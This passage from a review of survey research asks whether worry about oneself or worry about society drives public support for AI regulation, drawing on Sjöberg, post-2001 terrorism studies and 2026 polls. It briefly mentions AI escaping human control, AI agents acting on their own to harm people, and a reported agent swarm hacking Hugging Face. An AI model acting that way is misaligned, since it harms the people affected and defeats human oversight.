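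People who want a risk reduced also seem to care more about how bad the outcome would be than about how likely it is. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, asked people about a mixture of everyday and potentially fatal risks. They rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, at least as high as fatal ones, such as getting AIDS. These ratings mostly followed the probability of harm, but demand for risk reduction mostly followed the severity of the consequences, as it also did among the home insurance customers Sjöberg studied. In his later paper, he says that probability matters only up to a fairly low threshold, beyond which people accept that the event could happen.

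In Jones's calculation of how much it is worth paying to avoid extinction, cutting the probability from 1% to 0.5% also halves the amount. If Sjöberg is right, though, public demand for protection might hardly change, because the outcome would be just as terrible. This could make support for catastrophic-risk policy more durable, since reassuring expert estimates would do little to weaken it. Supporters could also have little interest in whether a particular rule lowers the probability.

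### When worry about oneself matters more

Sjöberg distinguishes general risk, which people see for others, from personal risk, which they see for themselves. These correspond roughly to societal and personal concern. Most people rate general risk higher than personal risk for most hazards. The difference is large for smoking and small for nuclear power, and on average it is larger for hazards that people think they can control. Sjöberg attributes the difference to people discounting others' ability or willingness to control a risk. He also reports that people seem to rate general risk when a questionnaire doesn't specify whose risk it means, so many older studies may have unintentionally measured judgments about society.

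Sjöberg's most important finding for AI regulation is that demand for society to reduce technological and environmental hazards, over which people feel little control, depends more on personal risk (the risk to oneself) than on general risk (the risk to the public). He notes that this may seem paradoxical, because we would naturally expect attitudes to public policy to depend on the risk to the public. For lifestyle hazards such as smoking, demand is most strongly linked to general risk.

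A plausible explanation is that people feel they can control some risks but not others. A drinker who believes he can handle alcohol sees no need for a law to protect him, so if he supports restrictions, he is probably thinking of other people. But nobody can avoid the fallout from a reactor accident by being careful, so people who fear one for themselves have a reason to demand government protection.

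This conflicts with the usual finding about economic policy. According to *Impersonal Influence*, even losing a job has little to do with support for measures to relieve economic hardship. If the public sees AI as it sees nuclear power, findings about economic voting may not apply to AI.

The evidence for Sjöberg's pattern has limits. His 2002 paper summarises earlier surveys without giving coefficients, so the size of the difference is unclear. For technological hazards, average ratings of personal and general risk are close together. If individuals give much the same answer to both questions, it is hard to tell from a regression which one matters. The pattern is also a correlation, so the direction of causation is unclear.

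Climate change belongs with the environmental hazards, because no household can protect itself by cutting its own emissions. Sjöberg's pattern implies that people who expect a warmer climate to hurt them personally should support climate policy most, even if most people think it will hurt others more. This is hard to test because climate policy also has personal costs. A family that lives on a flood plain and drives long distances has selfish reasons both to support and to oppose a carbon tax. A weak link between personal risk and support could therefore result from two strong effects that cancel out. AI regulation raises the same problem when a worker fears that AI will take her job and also depends on AI tools to do it.

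### Whether AI is more like smoking or nuclear power

Sjöberg's research on computers shows that the public doesn't always view a new technology the way it views nuclear power. In spring 1999, he and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes, and 65.7% responded. People worried about computer viruses and credit card fraud on the internet, and 40% avoided email and the internet. Only 2–3% had had a bad experience with information technology. Sjöberg and Fromm (2001) report in *Information Technology Risks as Seen by the Public* that respondents thought the risks of information technology applied mostly to other people, unlike in earlier studies of technological hazards. Their willingness to use it was strongly linked to their general attitude to computers and less clearly linked to the risks they saw.

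Sjöberg concluded that people believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could protect themselves from the risks of information technology. He therefore grouped it with lifestyle hazards and expected the public to demand less risk reduction for it than for nuclear power or genetic engineering.

He also expected this because people thought nothing could replace information technology. In two studies covering 13 technologies, people's views on whether a technology was replaceable helped explain their attitudes to most of them, though less than perceived risk or benefit did. His historical example is Sweden's first railway disaster, in December 1864, when a freight train hit a passenger train at Sandsjö station, killing seven people. Newspapers covered the accident for months, but there were hardly any calls to close the railways, because the alternative was slow, expensive and risky travel by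 road. Demands to phase out nuclear power were very strong in Sweden after the accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl, and many Swedes believed the country could get its electricity in other ways.

AI doesn't fit entirely into either class. The table sorts four possible harms by how well people can protect themselves, and applies Sjöberg's pattern to each. The sorting is an inference from his work on other hazards.

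| Possible harm from AI | What people can do to protect themselves | Closest class | Worry that should predict demand for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chatbot's bad medical advice | Check the advice or avoid chatbots | Lifestyle | Worry about others |
| Losing money to a scammer with a cloned voice | Agree a password with relatives, which reduces the risk | Between the two | Unclear |
| Losing a job because an employer adopts AI | Retrain, though the employer makes the decision | Mostly technological | Worry about oneself |
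| Dying because an AI system has escaped human control | Nothing | Technological | Worry about oneself |

People may not see these harms as the table classifies them. In Quinnipiac's polling, far more Americans saw a threat to jobs in general than to their own, a pattern closer to the Swedish answers about computers than to those about nuclear power. Workers who believe their skills will protect them may think of AI unemployment, like alcoholism, as something that happens to others. As long as they do, Sjöberg's pattern suggests that demand for job protection will depend mainly on societal concern. If layoffs spread and people lose confidence that they can protect themselves, personal concern could become the main source of demand.

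Nobody can control the risk of extinction alone. If Sjöberg's pattern holds, people who picture their own death should be the strongest supporters of rules on advanced AI. A survey could test this by asking separately about the danger to "you" and to "people in general".

### What happened after the attacks of 2001

The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 gave Americans reason to fear for themselves and for their country. Researchers could therefore study both kinds of worry about a physical danger that individuals could do little to prevent.

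Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2002), in *The consequences of terrorism*, surveyed 1,221 residents of Long Island and Queens, close to the destroyed World Trade Center. Respondents clearly distinguished between the threat to themselves and the threat to the nation, although the two were related. Personal threat did not affect how much economic damage they expected terrorism to do, but it did affect their own behaviour. Huddy, Feldman and Weber (2006) explain in *The Political Consequences of Perceived Threat and Felt Insecurity* that people who felt personally threatened handled their mail more cautiously, spent more time with their families, put off or cancelled flights and used public transport in Manhattan less. This was true even after the researchers accounted for how much risk people saw for Americans in general.

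The results suggest that people respond to personal danger mainly by protecting themselves, while their views of national problems depend on other things. But the New York survey included no questions about policies for limiting terrorism, so it cannot show whether personal threat leads people to demand government action.

Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) did ask about policy in a national telephone survey of 1,549 adults between October 2001 and March 2002, reported in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*. About 86% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack on the United States, and 68% were concerned that they themselves, a friend or a relative would be a victim. The researchers also asked how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

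They then estimated how support for various policies differed between people with low and high perceived threat, and between people with low and high anxiety. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the probability that a politically moderate white man, average in other respects, would support each policy.

| Position | Effect of high perceived threat | Effect of high anxiety |
|---|---|---|
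| Approves of President Bush's performance | +10 | −8 |
| Supports military action in Afghanistan | +21 | −14 |
| Wants the US to play an active part in the world | +11 | −10 |
| Wants the US to take the leading role in the world | +24 | −14 |
| Supports special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
| Supports extra security checks on Arab visitors | +19 | +11 (not significant) |
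| Supports tighter visa restrictions | +19 | −5 (not significant) |

Perceived threat increased support for every policy. Anxiety reduced support for action abroad, which the researchers attribute to anxious people avoiding risks such as a retaliatory attack. Anxiety had no clear effect on support for domestic security measures, which posed little danger to most respondents. This suggests that people who are anxious about AI may not simply want the strictest policy. They might welcome safety testing but oppose a national halt to development if they believe it would leave their country exposed to a rival's systems.

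This study provides limited evidence about personal versus societal concern because its measure of perceived threat combines the two. The researchers statistically grouped questions that people answered in similar ways, and the question about personal danger fell partly into the threat group and partly into the anxiety group. Its loadings, which measure how closely a question is tied to a group, were 0.49 for threat and 0.35 for anxiety. The two questions about the nation had loadings of 0.87 and 0.84 for threat. High perceived threat therefore mostly means worry about the country, with some personal worry included. The personal question also mentioned friends and relatives, so it mixed personal concern with group concern.

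The direction of causation is also uncertain. The questions about emotions covered both the attacks and the American response, so some respondents may have felt anxious because they disliked the policy. The researchers partly addressed this by interviewing the same people again in October 2002 and asking only about their feelings toward terrorists. Answers in the two interviews were strongly correlated (0.54), and anxiety about terrorists was associated with opposition to the Iraq war.

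Joslyn and Haider-Markel (2007), in *Sociotropic Concerns and Support for Counterterrorism Policies*, used survey data from the autumn of 2001 to compare personal concern with perceptions of how concerned the public was. Perceived public concern was the strongest and most consistent predictor of attitudes across several counterterrorism policies. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly comparing worry about oneself with worry about society, but someone can believe that the public is terrified without thinking that the country is in much danger. People who think that everyone around them is alarmed may also support tough measures because these seem to be the accepted view. Something similar could happen with AI, since people can learn from polls that alarm is widespread.

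News about terrorism can also change whose danger people have in mind. *Social Identity and Group Emotion* (2019) reports an experiment that varied how news stories shown to a national sample of Americans depicted terrorist threats and American military strength. The stories could lead people to understand their feelings as those of members of a group. These group emotions affected attitudes to outsiders unconnected to the threat, while individual emotions did not. The experiment measured hostility to outsiders, so it is only indirect evidence of what might drive support for regulation. But it suggests that group concern can have effects of its own that surveys miss if they ask only about "you" and "the country".

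Personal feelings can also strengthen the effect of worry about the country. Huddy, Feldman and Weber returned to the national survey to study what they call felt security, a long-standing sense of personal safety rather than anxiety about a particular event. Most Americans still felt secure after the attacks. Among the minority who did not, those who saw a high threat of future terrorism were more supportive of limits on civil liberties, tougher visa checks and the war in Afghanistan.

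If the same is true of AI, then of two people equally convinced that it endangers the country, the one who already feels unsafe would want stricter rules. A regression that only adds the effects of personal and societal concern would miss this. It would also need a term that multiplies the two concerns, so that the effect of societal concern could depend on how secure a person feels.

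## How worried people say they are for themselves and for society

After the September 11 attacks, researchers asked Americans separately about the danger to the country and the danger to themselves. AI polls seldom ask both, but most of their questions mention who might be harmed, so the questions can still be sorted into worry about society and worry about oneself. All the polls below are of Americans, and most are from 2026.

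### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac's second 2026 survey reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and about half of those were very concerned. Asked about their own lives, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good from day to day, and 34% thought the opposite. The two results don't measure a gap between personal and societal worry, because someone can worry about a possible catastrophe and still expect AI to be useful in the meantime.

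Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Humans using AI were the greater worry for 52% of respondents, and autonomous agents for 33%. Respondents had to choose between the two, and many probably fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

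AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, conducted its poll at almost the same time, from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The worries Labow describes are all about the country. These figures would reflect a truck driver's fear for his own job only through his opinion of the pace or of what the government's priorities should be.

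Group concern appears mainly in questions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. In September, 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. In the March poll, opponents chose their reasons from a list, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Opposition to data centres therefore mixes worry about personal harms, such as higher electricity bills, with worry about harms to the town, such as water shortages.

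Alarming news may have raised some of the September figures. Claims Journal mentions a series of security breaches over the summer, including one in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But people gave similar answers to similar questions before the summer. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and in March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

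### What people want done

Support for regulation varies with how it is measured, as the table below shows. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, in February–March and June–July. Both included a question on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an August survey that contrasted strict regulation because of AI's risks with minimal regulation to promote innovation.

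| Position | Share of adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is important for the US to establish guardrails for AI | 91% | Quinnipiac, September |
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac, September |
| Safety should come before innovation | 81% | Claims Journal, on the same survey |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | Quinnipiac, March |
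| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| AI should be strictly regulated | 59% | Rutgers, August |
| Companies should slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac, September |
| Companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac, September |

Respondents could choose slowing down or stopping but not both, so the two shares add up to 77%. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Rutgers figure is lower than the general ones partly because respondents had to weigh regulation against innovation, and 25% preferred minimal regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation, and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. These goals may conflict, and Claims Journal notes that the poll doesn't show how people rank them.

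Most Democrats and most Republicans want more regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Labow reports a similar gap on the pace of AI, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans found too quick. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue, since 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

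Some of this support may come from distrust of AI companies more than from worry about a particular harm. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers with AI, and 78% thought they were trying to gain more power for themselves. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew study by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Many people who want rules therefore doubt that the rules will work, so they could quickly lose interest once a law passes or quickly ask for a tougher one.

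### Changes since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest series on worry about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, covered 3,488 adults. The table gives the percentage Pew reported as more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
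|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT became available. Pew Research Center notes that its 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that wording can't explain the jump because the 2021 and 2022 figures are almost the same. The total has been flat since 2023, but concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

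Pew did not specify whose daily life it was asking about, so respondents may have answered about themselves or about everyone. Worry about jobs nationwide, a more specific societal concern, has kept growing. The share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a higher share, 79%, up from 73% in 2025.

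Most trends come from surveys that interview different people each time, or from panels whose results are published only as totals. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both of its surveys and compared each person's two answers. On average, their views of AI's effect on the country and of government regulation barely changed in four months, and chance could explain the small shifts. But opposition to data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Individual answers changed more than the averages did. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that nobody's position relative to the others had changed. Some people had changed their minds, and others had probably answered a hard question imprecisely. Imprecise answers make the link between a worry and anything else look weaker, as they did with the Swedish answers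 about personal finances.

### The gap within a single survey

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, first on "society" and then on "you, personally". Gottfried and colleagues report that 40% expected a negative impact on society and 31% on themselves, while 16% expected a positive impact on society and 23% on themselves. More people were unsure about themselves (19%) than about society (13%), which fits Hearn's finding that people are uncertain how a distant economic force will affect them.

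The gap was similar across age groups, at 11 points among adults under 30 and 9 points among both those aged 30 to 49 and those 50 and over.

The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Pew Research Center's (2026) published question list puts the society question first and includes an instruction to vary the order of the answers, but not of the two questions. In Hearn's experiment in Japan, asking the national question first changed people's answers about themselves.

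Four other surveys asked people about effects on both themselves and society. Balara (2026) reports an April Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various aspects of life. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, describes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking. The fourth is Quinnipiac's March poll, which included questions on jobs.

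| Survey | Worry about others | Worry about oneself | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News) | AI hurts people's daily lives: 38% | AI hurts my own personal life: 30% | 8 |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Negative impact on society: 40% | Negative impact on me: 31% | 9 |
| EIG | AI threatens the availability or quality of jobs: 42% | AI threatens my career: 24% | 18 |
| Travis M. (Clearer Thinking) | High concern about effects on society: 55% | High concern about effects on my life: 35% | 20 |
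| Quinnipiac, March | AI will reduce job opportunities: 70% | AI may make my job obsolete (employed people only): 30% | 40 |

In every survey, people worried more about others than about themselves, by 8 to 40 points. The gap is smallest where the two questions are most alike. The choice of topic also matters a lot. In the Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, and comparing that figure with the 30% for voters' own lives would give a gap of 26 points rather than 8.

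Measured levels of personal worry also depend on who is counted. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 29% of adults were worried that they could lose their job or have their hours cut because of AI. Excluding the 30% of the sample who did not work, the share was about 41% (29 ÷ 70), well above Quinnipiac's 30% of employed adults. Annenberg's question covered reduced hours as well as job loss, and people may find it easier to imagine having their hours cut than their occupation becoming obsolete.

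Whether a gap is growing can also depend on how it is measured, as with Quinnipiac's two job questions. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. The gap widened by five percentage points, but it narrowed in relative terms, because the second share was 38% as large as the first in 2025 and 43% as large in 2026.

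Totals cannot show whether the same people hold both worries, but Travis M. could compare each participant's two answers. He found that 43% were more concerned about society than about their own lives, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4%, about ten people, were more concerned about themselves. Clearer Thinking recruited the participants through its own online platform, so they are not a random sample of Americans, and people who answer two similar questions in a row may try to be consistent. Even so, the result suggests that hardly anyone worries about AI for purely personal reasons, so researchers would have very few such people to compare with everyone else.

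The participants also rated 16 specific concerns, including deepfakes, scams, job losses and superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in nearly every domain). People who were worried about one tended to be worried about the others. The average correlation between concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variance in the answers. This resembles the general sensitivity to risk that Sjöberg found in studies of other hazards. Age, sex, politics, income and other traits together explained only 8% of the variance in people's average concern.

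### Ford's translation rate

*Substance or Spectacle?*, a July 2026 bulletin by economist George Ford for the Phoenix Center, a policy think tank in Washington, examines how workers' views of other workers' prospects relate to their views of their own. The data, however, come from a Pew survey of December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Pew asked whether AI would have a major, minor or no impact over the next 20 years on workers generally and on the respondent personally. Among roughly 5,100 employed people who gave usable answers, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves. Among all adults, including those without jobs, 28% expected a major impact on themselves, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*.

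Ford's "translation rate" is the share of workers who expect a major impact on themselves among those who expect one on workers generally, minus the same share among those who don't. After Ford adjusted for industry, age, income and other traits, the rate was about 0.45. It would be 1 if everyone applied their view of the workforce to themselves, and 0 if the two beliefs were unrelated. A rate of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of workers who expect a major general impact also expect one on themselves, and Ford stresses that it doesn't show that one belief causes the other.

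Ford then compared heavy and light users of AI. If using AI makes the threat to one's own job more vivid, the translation rate should be higher among heavy users. If seeing AI make mistakes reassures people, the rate should be lower. If people have a fixed tendency to think themselves safer than others, use should make no difference. Because heavy and light users differ in other ways, Ford reweighted the light users to match the heavy users on the traits Pew had measured. The table shows the resulting probability that a worker expected a major impact on themselves.

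| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Does not expect a major impact on workers generally | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Expects a major impact on workers generally | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Translation rate | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The translation rate was therefore about ten points higher among heavy users, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Ford concludes that familiarity makes the issue feel personal, and predicts that the gap will close as more people use AI.

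As with other risks, the gap doesn't prove that workers are underestimating their own risk, because some jobs are safer than others. A translation rate below 1 doesn't prove it either, since a roofer and a translator may agree about the workforce but have good reason to give different answers about themselves. To separate accurate judgments from optimistic bias, researchers would have to know each worker's true risk, which they can't yet know because AI's effects over 20 years haven't happened.

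Two features of the data limit what Ford's result can show about worry. Pew asked about a "major impact", which could be good or bad, so a programmer who expected AI to double her pay counts as concerned in Ford's terms. Pew also relied on respondents' own impressions of how often they used AI, and heavy users were those who reported interacting with it several times a day or almost constantly. In December 2022, 28% of all adults gave one of those answers. Few of them can have been using chatbots that often so soon after ChatGPT appeared. Many were probably thinking of voice assistants or recommendations on their phones, so the measure may partly capture how aware people were that they were using AI. Ford also acknowledges that heavy users may have jobs that are more exposed to AI, and that people may use AI more because they already see a connection between it and their work.

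### Whether people who use AI worry less

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) survey seems to show the opposite. Workers who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. EIG suggests that using AI may ease workers' fears by showing them its limits, much like exposure therapy, or by showing them how it can help them.

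The two findings are compatible because EIG compares how many users and non-users see a threat, while Ford measures how closely a person's two beliefs go together. Their questions also differ, so a heavy user who expects AI to change her job completely and is glad of it could be both one of Ford's concerned workers and one of the 31% in EIG's survey who saw AI as an opportunity for their career. But the two explanations conflict, since Ford thinks use makes people take the threat to themselves more seriously and EIG thinks it reassures them. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because people chose for themselves whether to use AI.

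Annenberg's February–March survey offers a partial check. In it, 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, against 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Among people with jobs, about 42% of heavy users, 38% of light users and 46% of non-users worried about their own jobs, but the sample had so few working non-users that differences of this size could be due to chance. The raw shares of 31%, 27% and 26% seem to support Ford, but they include people without jobs, who made up 43% of non-users. Heavy users were clearly less pessimistic about the country, but not clearly more or less worried about themselves. That would narrow the gap between personal and societal worry among heavy users, as Ford predicts, but because they worry less about others, which is closer to EIG's account.

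Using AI doesn't remove worry about it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users described themselves as worried, compared with half of all adults. EIG found that general pessimism mattered more than AI use. Beliefs such as that good jobs are hard to find or that America no longer values hard work accounted for nearly half of the variation its model could explain, while AI use accounted for a little over a third.

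### Why a widespread worry may explain little

We can't tell from levels of worry alone whether worry causes support for regulation. Comparing support among worried and unworried people can miss even a large effect when almost everyone is worried.

Suppose 95% of people worry about society, and this worry raises the probability that a person supports a rule from 50% to 80%. Overall support is then 78.5%, which is 28.5 points higher than if nobody had the worry. Yet the worry explains only about 2.5% of the variance in support, because just 5% of people are without it. If half the population had the worry, the same effect on each person would explain about 10%. With 95% worried, a poll of 1,000 people would include only about 50 who are not, and the margin of error on their support would be about 14 points either way.

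If 30% of people also have a personal worry that raises their support by 20 points, whether or not they worry about society, it adds only 6 points to total support. But it accounts for about twice as much of the difference between people as the societal worry does. A researcher who ranked the two by how well they predict individual answers would call personal worry more important, even though most of the public's support came from worry about society. This is a version of Kramer's objection, with a shared worry in place of a shared economy.

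Near-universal support for guardrails causes a similar problem. Only 7% of Quinnipiac's September respondents, about 84 of 1,202, thought guardrails were unimportant, which is too few to show much about what sets them apart. The public is more divided over whether to slow or stop AI development, so answers to that question are more likely to show which worries matter.

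## Which kind of worry predicts support for regulation in surveys

Researchers have to compare people within a single survey to find out which kind of worry predicts support for regulation. Few surveys on AI let them do this well, because most ask about only one kind of worry or average several kinds into one score.

### Exposure to AI at work

Grant and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using surveys in Britain and the United States to compare exposure to AI at work with concern about the country as predictors of support for regulation. Britain has a stronger tradition of government intervention in the economy than the United States, so a pattern that holds in both is less likely to be specific to one country. Their paper is forthcoming in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. Nuffield College's *Academic Profile* of Zack Grant lists it with a subtitle that states the finding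 on exposure, "Occupational Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Increases Support for AI Regulation".

The effect of exposure is evidence that a personal stake matters, but it doesn't show whether worry about the country matters more.

Exposure to AI at work has an advantage over worry as a predictor because support for regulation is unlikely to cause it. People don't choose their occupations because they want AI regulated. But translators, who are more exposed than plumbers, also differ from them in education, income and politics, and any of these could produce part of the link between exposure and support. Kramer's objection is less of a threat here because it implies that the estimate is too small, which wouldn't undermine the finding that an effect exists.

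Exposure is also a poor predictor of what a worker expects to happen. In a representative British survey, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, found that 24% of workers expected to lose from AI in their jobs, 10% expected to gain, and about two thirds expected neither. These expectations correlated with experts' ratings of each occupation's exposure, but education, sex, age and employment sector mattered too. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, found that highly exposed workers tend to anticipate better earnings and job prospects, and that they were less supportive of redistribution and of the left.

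Exposure to AI seems to go with more support for regulating it and less support for redistributing income. One possible reason is that a programmer who expects AI to raise her pay dislikes the idea of taxing the gain, but still wants rules that stop her employer from using AI to replace her. Self-interest would then explain both opinions, even though she isn't currently worried about her job. The average effect of exposure would also combine hopeful workers with frightened ones.

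### Risk to society in seven countries

A much larger survey found no link between occupation and support. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation ranged from 4.77 out of 7 in India to 5.59 in China, and was 5.40 in the United States. The table shows the differences their regression found between groups when comparing people within the same country.

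| Group | Compared with | Difference in support (points on the 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as a risk to human society | Sees it as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Sees it as neither | Sees it as an opportunity | −0.21 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly | Got at least one wrong | +0.26 |
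| Professionals and managers | Not in the labour force | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Manual workers | Not in the labour force | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Economic left | Centre | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Economic right | Centre | −0.04 (not significant) |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that occupation made no difference because people in all kinds of work fear losing jobs to AI. There are two other explanations. Their four occupational groups are very broad, with surgeons and translators both counted among professionals and managers, so the survey could easily miss an effect of exposure like the one Grant and colleagues report. The regression also holds perceived risk to society fixed. If a translator who is losing work concludes that AI is bad for society, her support for rules will count as an effect of societal risk, even though losing work led her to that conclusion.

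The link with perceived risk is weaker than the table may suggest. Before any adjustment, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting it regulated was only 0.11, so one answer accounts for about 1% of the variance in the other. This is partly because people who see AI as an opportunity also want rules. Chinese respondents were both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to agree that it requires regulation, which lowers the pooled correlation. Also, only about 61% of respondents passed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". Someone who clicks the middle option throughout will look neutral about both risk and regulation, which might be why the neutral group had the lowest support.

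### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose was either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation in AI;
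- either governments or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred and rated both. Because the features were assigned at random, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to involve governments or international rules. If people chose safety proposals more often, the reason must be the word "safety" and whatever it brought to mind.

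Across 256,302 proposals, respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. They always chose one of two proposals, so they picked roughly 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. These figures understate the preference because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. In the other pairs, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%). Who made the rules and whether they were international each shifted choices by only about 3 points.

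The gap was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, neither statistically significant. China had the highest agreement that AI requires regulation but the weakest preference for safety, so many people there may have had in mind rules that help AI develop, which a general question about regulation doesn't distinguish from safety rules. Similarly, agreement that AI requires regulation rose with education and income, but the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three.

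Before each set of choices, respondents said whether AI in that field would affect them personally and, if so, whether positively or negatively. In all three fields, people who expected a negative effect preferred safety more strongly than people who expected a positive one. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted this result before collecting the data. They had also correctly predicted that people who saw AI as a risk to society would prefer safety more strongly.

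We can't tell from the experiment which of these worries matters more. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals but not respondents' worries, so the comparison between worried and unworried people is a correlation. They also split the sample by one worry at a time. A man who expects to lose his job to AI probably also thinks it is bad for society, and he would then count as worried in both comparisons. The personal comparison leaves out everyone who expected no effect, because they skipped the second question.

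If personal stakes were the main reason people preferred safety, the gap should be largest for the workplace, because most people are more likely to encounter AI at work than on a battlefield. The gap was 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. This fits a general attitude to AI better than concern about one's own job, although people may also have preferred safety in warfare because the possible harm is so severe.

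### Slowing and banning AI

Perceived risk predicts support much better when the question is about restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. One score measures support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation, based on three questions. The other averages support for banning AI smarter than humans, for a global ban on data centres big enough to train it, and for a global ban on developing sentient AI. The mean scores were 4.79 for slowing development and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of the 7-point scale.

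The regression controlled for trust, politics, age, income and other traits. People who scored one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher in support for bans. That is about 0.8 of a point for slowing and one point for bans on the seven-point scales. Trust and personal traits alone explained 28% of the variance in support for slowing AI and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

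The raw correlations between perceived risk and support were 0.60 and 0.64 in the study by Bullock and colleagues, against 0.11 in the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg. Much of the difference probably arises because Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI, which divides people more than the idea that AI needs rules. They also measured risk with four questions rather than one, which reduces the effect of careless answers.

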